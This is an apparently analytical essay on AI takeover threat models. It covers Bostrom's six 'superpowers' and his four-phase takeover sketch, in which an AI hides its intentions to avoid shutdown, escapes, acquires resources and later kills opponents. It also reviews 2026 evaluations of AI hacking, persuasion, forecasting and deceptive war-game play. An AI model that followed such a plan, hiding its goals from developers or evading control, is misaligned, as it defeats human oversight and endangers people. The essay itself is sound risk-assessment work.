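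Some critics doubt the first superpower, intelligence amplification. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review of Bostrom's book, collects their objections. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster, which counts against the idea that an AI's extra effort would speed up its own improvement. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. In that case, computers might one day be as smart as people and have quicker access to knowledge, but not become much smarter.

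Bengio made his suggestion in 2015 and called it no more than an informed guess. He has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning about dangerous AI. Part of Hanson's objection now looks weaker, because developers of language models have found that one training process can improve a system's coding, writing and reasoning together, which is something like a single place to improve many skills. Hanson's further conclusion, that one project could not improve vastly faster than the rest of the world, is harder to dismiss because other projects can use similar training methods.

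*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom switches between several meanings of "intelligence". These include something like IQ, which mostly measures mathematical, spatial and verbal abilities; skill at prediction and planning; and the many human cognitive abilities together. If Bostrom means something like IQ, he has to explain how a higher score would lead to political acumen. If he means all cognitive abilities together, a superintelligent AI has political acumen by definition. The chain above avoids this ambiguity because it starts from one skill, AI research, and the question becomes what the AI would need to build each of the others.

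### Whether intelligence amplification matters most

*Superintelligence 8* records a prompt from the reading group's discussion proposing that intelligence amplification "seems much more important than the others". Bostrom's wider views make this appealing. He wrote in a short 2009 essay that human brain power is arguably the main factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If so, a system that can produce more brain power can speed up everything else.

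One commenter agreed that intelligence amplification was probably the most important superpower but denied that it was the only starting point. An AI with superhuman social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money and ordinary social skills could probably do the same, and it could get the money by hacking or by productive work. An AI skilled at technology research could also make money if it had some basic ability to navigate the economy. The commenter thought a human level of strategy would be enough for all of this.

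The reply shows that an AI could begin without being good at AI research. But in each of these examples, the AI uses its superpower to get people to do AI research for it, so it still depends on amplification. It would also have to wait while people did the work, and they might wonder what they were building. An AI that could do the research itself would be faster and need fewer people to cooperate.

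An AI could also try to skip amplification. Another commenter imagined one that only traded shares and made trillions of dollars. Someone replied that the world would close the stock markets rather than let one trader become so dominant. Someone else thought that trading might earn billions, but that the AI would have to buy and run companies to go further. These answers are fairly convincing, and they apply beyond finance, since a narrow superpower that depends on an institution is useful only while people keep that institution running.

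A commenter also pointed out that amplification could slow an AI down, because an AI that changes its own architecture might have to relearn what it knew. It would then make sense for the AI to learn only the skills it needed for self-improvement until its design had settled. The commenter added that much military, government and technical information is secret, so the AI would have to earn trust before it could learn it. All this could take long enough for a competing project to catch up. If the AI could copy its knowledge into each new version, relearning would cause little delay, but the AI would still have to wait for access to secrets.

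### The four phases of a takeover

Bostrom sketches a takeover in four phases and explicitly connects strategizing with the third. The uses listed in the table suggest which phases the other five superpowers belong to.

1. Before criticality. Researchers build a seed AI, meaning one that can help to improve itself. At first they do most of the work, and the AI gradually takes over more of it. It has no superpower yet, but its skill at intelligence amplification is growing.
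2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes the main source of its own progress, and an intelligence explosion follows. It uses intelligence amplification, perhaps to develop all the superpowers it still lacks.
3. Covert preparation. The AI uses strategizing to make a robust long-term plan, and hides its intentions so that nobody shuts it down. Social manipulation would help it to seem harmless. If it needs to escape it can also use hacking, and economic productivity could pay for its preparations.
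4. Overt implementation. The AI no longer needs to hide and carries out its plan, perhaps by killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Any new weapons would come from technology research.

The order matters because in Bostrom's scenario the intelligence explosion ends before the covert preparation begins, so the AI is already strongly superintelligent when it does most of its deceiving. But its developers are also watching during the first two phases. If its goals were already misaligned, it would have to hide them with whatever social skill it had at the time. It might also need more computers than its developers would provide, and have to look for them elsewhere before it had all six superpowers.

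Bostrom concludes that such a system would probably reshape the Earth to suit its goals if it had no "intellectual peers" and there were no "effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". The condition about peers follows from his standard for a superpower, which compares the AI with the rest of civilisation, including any peers. If another system is roughly as good at hacking, neither has the hacking superpower.

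Two misaligned AIs could still cooperate against people. The collective disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth premise would not require any of the AIs to have a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

*Superintelligence 5* summarises an earlier chapter in which Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at ordinary ones.

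The post uses the example of finding a fact on the internet to compare the benefits of speed and numbers. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person, unless they had a clever way to divide the search. Large organisations can also be slow to think. The retailer Target may spend months working out good procedures against theft, but when someone steals chewing gum, the response is only as fast as the employee who handles it.

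Groups benefit from their members' varied knowledge. A thousand copies of one AI would lack this advantage if they all had the same blind spots, although a single fast system could also try several approaches one after another. Carlsmith thinks copies might coordinate and share information much better than human groups do, which would remove some of the usual difficulties of working in large groups.

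In a takeover, speed would help most with hacking and strategizing, where the AI's opponents have to react in time. Numbers would help with economic productivity and with persuading many people at once. Quality would matter most in technology research, where the AI might find a design no human team would have thought of. Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could ultimately create the other two. But an AI that its developers might shut down next month could not count on having enough time to do this.

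Bostrom's case that digital minds could be far superior starts with hardware. Computer components can be about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These figures make it hard to believe that human speed is near the limit. However, a digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel and an AI may need a huge number of operations for each thought.

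The value of numbers is harder to judge. A commenter on the post compared four lists of important discoveries with the growth of science, and found that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so total output had hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read, or even know about, most of what other scientists produce. Others replied that the easy discoveries come first. A physicist who had worked on graphene described publishing a simple experiment, then two increasingly complicated ones. The physicist also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

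Both explanations fit the figures, and both suggest that a million AI scientists would achieve much less than a million times what one would. If discoveries are getting harder, an AI faces the same difficulty as everyone else, but if the problem is organisation, copies that could share everything they learned might largely avoid it. The commenter who blamed organisation thought that fixing it would have results similar to a sudden intelligence explosion.

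### Carlsmith's lower threshold

Carlsmith uses a much lower standard than Bostrom. He counts an AI system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy in business, war and politics, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate the tasks almost completely.

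The two lists cover similar ground, though Carlsmith's has no separate entry for economic productivity or for intelligence amplification, which he can treat as a kind of research and engineering. The main difference is whom the AI has to beat. An AI could meet Carlsmith's definition in every task on his list and have none of Bostrom's superpowers, because the best human hacker, for example, is much weaker than all hackers and security teams together. Carlsmith himself notes that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not mean outperforming the best human groups with the best technology, including AI.

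He deliberately set a low threshold to include any system whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, and he accepts that some of these systems might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. He also warns that the tasks that confer power can change as technology and society do. For example, hacking skill would be worth less if every bank had excellent automated defences.

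Copying could close some of the gap between the two standards. Millions of copies of an AI slightly better than the best human programmer might do more programming than everyone else combined, if the AI had the computers to run them and its opponents lacked similar systems. Copying would help much less with strategy. Carlsmith's threshold therefore marks when to start worrying about a system, while Bostrom's is closer to what the system would need to win against determined, well-equipped opponents.

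### What the lists leave out

None of Bostrom's six superpowers is physical. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the outline of his reasoning, attributes to a superintelligence the "cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on Earth under its control. But a cognitive skill gives an AI physical means only if there are people or machines to carry out its instructions. One commenter in the reading group worried more about an AI that ran a shipping business than about one that traded shares, because the shipping AI would know how to act in the physical world. Carlsmith lists automated infrastructure and human labour separately from skills such as hacking. He expects factories, vehicles and weapons that run without people to be much easier for an AI to control, and thinks there may be many more of them by the time such an AI exists.

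Readers suggested other additions. One proposed discoveries in physics, which might speed up technology or even help an AI escape confinement, though technology research arguably covers this already. Secrecy, which Carlsmith also lists, depends less on the AI's skill than on how closely people are watching.

Legitimacy and trust are more serious omissions. A general can move an army because soldiers accept the general's right to command it, and money in a bank account is useful only while the bank honours it. An AI might win some of this acceptance through social manipulation, but it might also get it without manipulating anyone. Sotala lists several reasons people might free an AI or put it in charge of a company. They might want to keep up with competitors, believe the AI is safe, think it deserves freedom, or have criminal plans for it. They might also be desperate, for instance if they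 are close to death and hope it can save them.

He also imagines an AI that officially only gives advice. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the AI runs the company. This AI would need very good business judgement and a long record of success, but it would not have to outperform the rest of civilisation combined at anything. Bostrom's standard could therefore make such a system look less dangerous than it is.

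Trust is also easy to lose. People who gave an AI control of a company could try to take it back once they saw what the AI was doing, and banks could freeze its accounts. An AI that had relied on its reputation would then need a way to force people to obey, such as weapons or control of the power supply. If it didn't already have one, it would have to get one while people were trying to shut it down.

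## How capable current AI systems are in the six skills

No published test shows that an AI system has any of Bostrom's six superpowers. Nearly all the tests from 2025 and 2026 compare AI systems with individual people or small teams, so they are better evidence about Carlsmith's lower threshold of outperforming the best human experts. AI systems have passed that threshold at persuading strangers in text conversations. They are about as good as professional forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and the best systems can take over a simulated company network that nobody is defending. There is less evidence on the other three skills.

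### Hacking

The British government tests AI models' hacking skills on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the testers estimate would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

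A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment.

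The institute also measures the pace of progress with shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single program. It estimates how long each task would take an expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the February trend, but the tasks can no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

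These networks are easier targets than real ones. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is actively defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who could try ten times would get through at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided that the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the failures. But a company with a competent security team might shut the attacker out after the first failure.

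The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. OpenAI's agents did break into a real target, the AI company Hugging Face, in July 2026. But one break-in does not show how often such attacks would succeed against defended networks, and the institute was still building test networks with active monitoring and real-time response when it published its results.

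It also did not directly compare the models with the world's best hackers. The 20-hour figure is an estimate of how long people would need, and a top team might be much faster or find a route that the models missed. On undefended networks, the best models are at least doing the work of skilled professionals, and can do it at any hour and in many copies.

The evidence gives no reason to think that any model has the hacking superpower. The AI Security Institute notes that defenders are also using recent models and have reported significant advances in finding flaws. A model that attackers and defenders can both rent makes both more capable. Attackers benefit more if defenders are slow to install fixes, but every attacker with the model shares that benefit, so it doesn't give one AI an advantage over everyone else.

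### Social manipulation

The best evidence that AI systems can beat experts at one of the six skills comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI who argued for it. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person.

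The human persuaders were skilled and had strong reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary online workers to find the most persuasive ones. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

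| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at each point. They then made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's.

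The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers forced the AI to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

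In Bostrom's terms, this is more like a speed superintelligence than a quality superintelligence. The AI argued in writing as well as a champion debater and could produce several times as much text, but it did not find an argument that no human would have thought of. Being able to write more is still a large practical advantage, because an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once and nobody will limit how fast it types.

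The fourth experiment tested whether people would also act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months.

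How much this matters for a takeover depends on what the AI needs people to do. Getting a password from an employee requires being persuasive for only a few minutes, but to win the loyalty of an army or a population, the AI would have to keep people persuaded for years or talk to them repeatedly. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or weaken.

The experiments also differ from a takeover because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A friend or a commanding officer may be far more persuasive than a stranger with better arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better than the people they recruited, and that an AI can only persuade people it can reach.

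AI systems have passed the standard of the best human experts at persuasion in text conversations between strangers. The experiments cannot show whether they are near Bostrom's standard, because each conversation had only one persuader. In a real conflict, an AI's target would also hear from family, colleagues and the news, and perhaps from another AI arguing the opposite.

### Strategizing: forecasting

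Any plan depends on predicting what will happen, and forecasting tournaments make this part of strategizing easy to score. Metaculus holds a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems give probabilities for events over the next few months. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Topics included the price of Brent crude oil, an outbreak of hantavirus and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

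In the cup before that, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this result as a statistical tie, since there were only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. A single win by an AI is subject to the same luck. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

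Forecasting well takes more than a good language model. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which give a standard model some news articles and prompt it for a probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the one entered in the spring cup came 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The leading bots have much more built around the model. Some combine models from different companies or use paywalled data.

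The people who enter the cup may not be the world's best forecasters either. Metaculus makes a stricter comparison by paying ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the same questions as the bots. It combines the Pros' answers into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots, chosen by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

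In the second quarter of 2025 the bots clearly lost, with a score of −20.03. Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reported a score of −0.26 for summer. Neither 2026 gap is large enough to rule out chance. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but in summer only four did.

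Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 in summer, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The extra bots were weaker forecasters, so this doesn't test what many copies of the best bot could do.

In another comparison, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI models against superforecasters, people whose predictions have been exceptionally accurate over many questions. In July 2026 it published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the difference was too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

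*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the announcement. It argues that an AI that bases its forecasts on market prices will change them whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to the news. In one case about the Federal Reserve, the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company says that language models have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large lead over the bots at Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

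Both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it, so the Metaculus comparison deserves the most weight. It suggests that the best bots now forecast events a few months ahead about as accurately as a team of very good human forecasters. A takeover plan might require forecasts years ahead. One forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better at that range, although AI forecasters have not existed long enough to check.

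Prediction markets give a rough idea of how AI compares with a much larger group, because a market's price combines the judgements of everyone who trades in it. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in that market's history, but the biggest winners among a large number of traders are usually lucky as well as skilled. A trader can also profit by finding a few wrong prices, without forecasting better than the market on every question.

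### Strategizing: war games

Forecasting contests do not test whether an AI can make a plan work against an opponent who is trying to stop it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move, then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

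The models often misled each other on purpose. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced, which made it look reliable, but it went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. The models also described their opponents fairly accurately. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000.

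The models' results were very different when games had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Still, differences this large suggest that neither model is a dependable strategist yet.

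In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. (A random accident, which the simulation includes by design, turned the attack into all-out nuclear war.) Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had always been restrained. Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 taking advantage of its reputation, which would be a small example of the patience that the takeover argument depends on. But GPT-5.2 was just as restrained in the games without a deadline, which it lost, so it may not have been waiting for the right time to attack.

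No model used any of the eight options for making a concession in any of the games, even when it was losing. In Bostrom's covert phase, an AI would have to accept setbacks to avoid alarming anyone, and these models showed no sign of that discipline. But they were playing leaders in a crisis and might behave differently in another role.

The models only played one another, so the games cannot show how they would do against experienced people. In an earlier study cited by Payne, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but that does not establish who would have won. All of these models now have stronger successors. There is no good evidence that AI has reached expert level in strategy against a live human opponent in a crisis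 like these.

### Intelligence amplification and technology research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

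In a system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a model, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the work and does it k times as fast as people would, while the rest takes as long as before. The pace of research is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If f is 0.26, the pace rises by at most 35%, even if the AI does its share instantly. The AI would have to do at least half of the work for the pace to double. This is a simplification, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, and supervising it takes people's time. But it shows why an AI can do a large share of the work and have only a modest effect on speed. That effect could grow quickly, since the share would pass half in early 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months.

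Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

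Two projects are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy. The result still fits Anthropic's figures, since agents that can build and run experiments but need people to judge the work would speed up research without taking it over. To meet Carlsmith's threshold for intelligence amplification, AI systems would have to outperform the best human researchers at the whole job, and they have not shown that they can. They are much further from Bostrom's standard, partly because other researchers can use the same AI systems.

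The AI Security Institute compares models' answers to biology and chemistry questions with those of people who have doctorates or similar professional experience. The experts answered 38% of the biology questions and 48% of the chemistry questions correctly. Frontier models have far surpassed them in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. The institute warns that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in a laboratory as a researcher with a doctorate. It also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment failed, and has seen considerable progress on both.

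AI systems have gone further in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Their solutions to important open problems helped change de Neufville's mind about forecasting, because he had doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, since one can often check a proof without knowing anything about the outside world, while the inventor of a new weapon or a better battery has to test whether it works. A model may therefore be among the best mathematicians and still be far from inventing more than all the world's laboratories combined.

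### Economic productivity

AI systems do some paid intellectual work far more cheaply than experts. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. The comparisons suggest that the two are about equally accurate on short-term questions.

Making people faster at one part of a job does not always produce much more of what customers want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). With a 180% increase, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

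One explanation is that writing code is no longer what holds projects back. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, test it and persuade people to use it. AI could eventually do more of this too, so the result measures how people were using the tools rather than a permanent limit on what AI can produce.

It does count against inferring economic power from skill at a single task. Nothing in these results comes close to Bostrom's economic superpower. But an AI might need far less income for a takeover than that superpower would bring in, and $1.94 million would pay for a lot of computing and hired help.

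### A prediction that AI would not pull far ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They accept that AI can far exceed people at games like chess, but think that few real-world tasks are like this. In many tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the human forecasters work in teams and have simple automated tools.

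The forecasting prediction has held so far, though narrowly. The bots have yet to win a season against the Pros, and this comparison is close to the right test because it sets a team of trained people against a team of good AI systems. The AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction, because it came in one short contest against individuals of varying skill and many of the questions were not about geopolitics.

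The bots improved from −20.03 to −0.26 in about a year. Results near zero would be expected at this stage whether or not people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are, the bots should catch up with them and then stop improving; if not, the bots should soon pull ahead. The next few seasons should therefore be much more informative than the last two.

If even the best possible forecaster could predict political events only slightly better than a good human team, a superintelligence would have to plan without being able to foresee such events much better than its opponents could. It could still react faster and prepare for more possibilities, but it would lack part of its expected advantage in strategizing.

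The persuasion results of Hackenburg and colleagues do not test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and although giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity costs them a little, many are glad to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier experiment, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Nobody has shown that an AI is better than trained people at getting someone to hand over their savings or betray their employer.

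The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion in general, an AI should not have beaten champion debaters by such a margin just by writing more. A defender could answer that the debaters lacked the tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared text. With a stock of prepared arguments, they might have closed some of the gap. But if they had closed it by pasting in text that an AI wrote for each conversation, it would be odd to count that as a human success.

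"Against their own interests" is also ambiguous, because people can act against their interests knowingly or because they have been deceived. Persuading a guard to knowingly help an AI take over the world would be extremely hard, but persuading the same guard that a request is routine might be easy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, which suggests that deception is the more realistic danger. An AI that is better than people at deception could get many people to act against their interests without having to convince them that they should.

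### The results by skill

The last two columns of the table apply Carlsmith's standard and Bostrom's.

| Skill | Main evidence | Better than the best human experts? | Better than the rest of civilisation combined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A model took over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, with no active defenders (AI Security Institute) | Professional level on undefended networks; unknown on defended ones | No evidence of this |
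| Social manipulation | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and raised over three times as much as canvassers; most of the effect faded within months (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Yes, in text conversations with strangers | Untested, since each conversation had only one persuader |
| Strategizing | Ten leading bots finished 0.26 points behind ten professional forecasters (Wilson); the war games had no human players (Payne) | About level on forecasts of a few months; unknown for long plans and live opponents | No |
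| Intelligence amplification | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research by its own models' rating, with no sustained doubling of pace; original authors rejected the agents' results on two projects (Kirgis and colleagues) | Not for whole projects | No |
| Technology research | Models far surpass experts with doctorates on biology questions (AI Security Institute) | On tests of knowledge; not shown for whole projects | No |
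| Economic productivity | Coding activity rose by up to 180% and software releases by 30% (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) | On price and speed in some tasks | No |

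## Predicting that the stronger player wins without predicting how

None of these tests set an AI against everyone who would oppose a takeover, and it is hard to imagine one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can be confident of the outcome anyway. Their chapter "We'd Lose", as AI Frontiers summarises it, compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People who play Stockfish can't predict its moves, but they can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is likewise an "easy call" that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though the strategy it would choose and the technology it would invent are "hard calls".

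According to the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter takes up questions beyond the comparison with chess, such as how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to build up a technological lead. But if the comparison is sound, nobody has to settle those questions before concluding that humanity would lose.

### Vingean uncertainty

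The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either. A writer would have to be as clever as such a character to work out what the character would do. Arbital, an online encyclopaedia where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, has an entry on *Vingean uncertainty*. This is the state of being less confident in predicting an intelligent agent's actions but more confident in predicting the result.

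The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves, but they still knew it would try to win.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent writes down how likely each legal move seems, and that a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the opponent should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the opponent overlooked, while one from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

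Yudkowsky's older essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes the point with a drive to the airport. The passenger cannot predict which way the driver will turn at each junction but can predict that they will arrive. But this prediction also relies on there being roads to the airport and nobody trying to stop the car. If there were armed roadblocks along the way, knowing that the driver was clever and wanted to get there would not be enough to predict that they would arrive.

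### Strategies that people would not recognise

Yudkowsky also has a stronger idea, explained in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't, and can use those facts to form plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw the plans in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might think of bringing in water from a river, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. According to *Strong uncontainability*, another version of the entry, even an exact blueprint would not help, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

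That version also gives arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and newly discovered ways to exploit it have often surprised people. Earlier generations would also have been wrong to think they already knew all the laws that mattered. On the other hand, chemistry is well enough understood to say that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that the physics of energy is so well understood that whatever a superintelligence built would probably be something people had at least considered.

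It is easier to put limits on how much energy an AI's machines could produce than on what it might say to get a guard to open a door. Games such as tic-tac-toe are too simple for strongly uncontainable play, but Arbital points out that every game takes place in the real world. A program that got onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Similarly, someone losing to a chess program can unplug the computer.

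### What a missing plan proves

People who cannot say how Stockfish will beat them still lose. Critics often ask exactly how an AI would take over, but the lack of an answer does not refute the argument. A flaw in one proposed plan doesn't refute it either. Kraus's objections to the story of Sable show that Sable's plan could have failed, but a superintelligence might have a better one.

Being unable to say how an AI would take over is not evidence that it would succeed. RandomBlue, which moves at random, is also unpredictable, and it loses. Arbital notes that even a program less competent than people overall can surprise them by searching for strategies in places they find hard to think about. People are confident in Stockfish because they have seen it and similar programs repeatedly beat strong players under the same rules, but no AI has a comparable record of taking over the world.

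The less likely people are to find a winning plan when one exists, the less their failure to find one should lower their estimate of an AI's chances. Suppose someone initially thinks an AI in some situation has a 50% chance of being able to win. If people would find a convincing plan only 20% of the time when there was one, their failure should lower this estimate to about 44% (0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). If they would find one 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

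These figures are invented, but the first case is more like a vast superintelligence, whose plans people might be unable to think of. The second is more like an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human", which Yudkowsky and Soares also expect to win. Human geniuses could have thought of most of what such an AI would try, so it is reasonable to ask anyone who predicts that it would win for a plan it could use.

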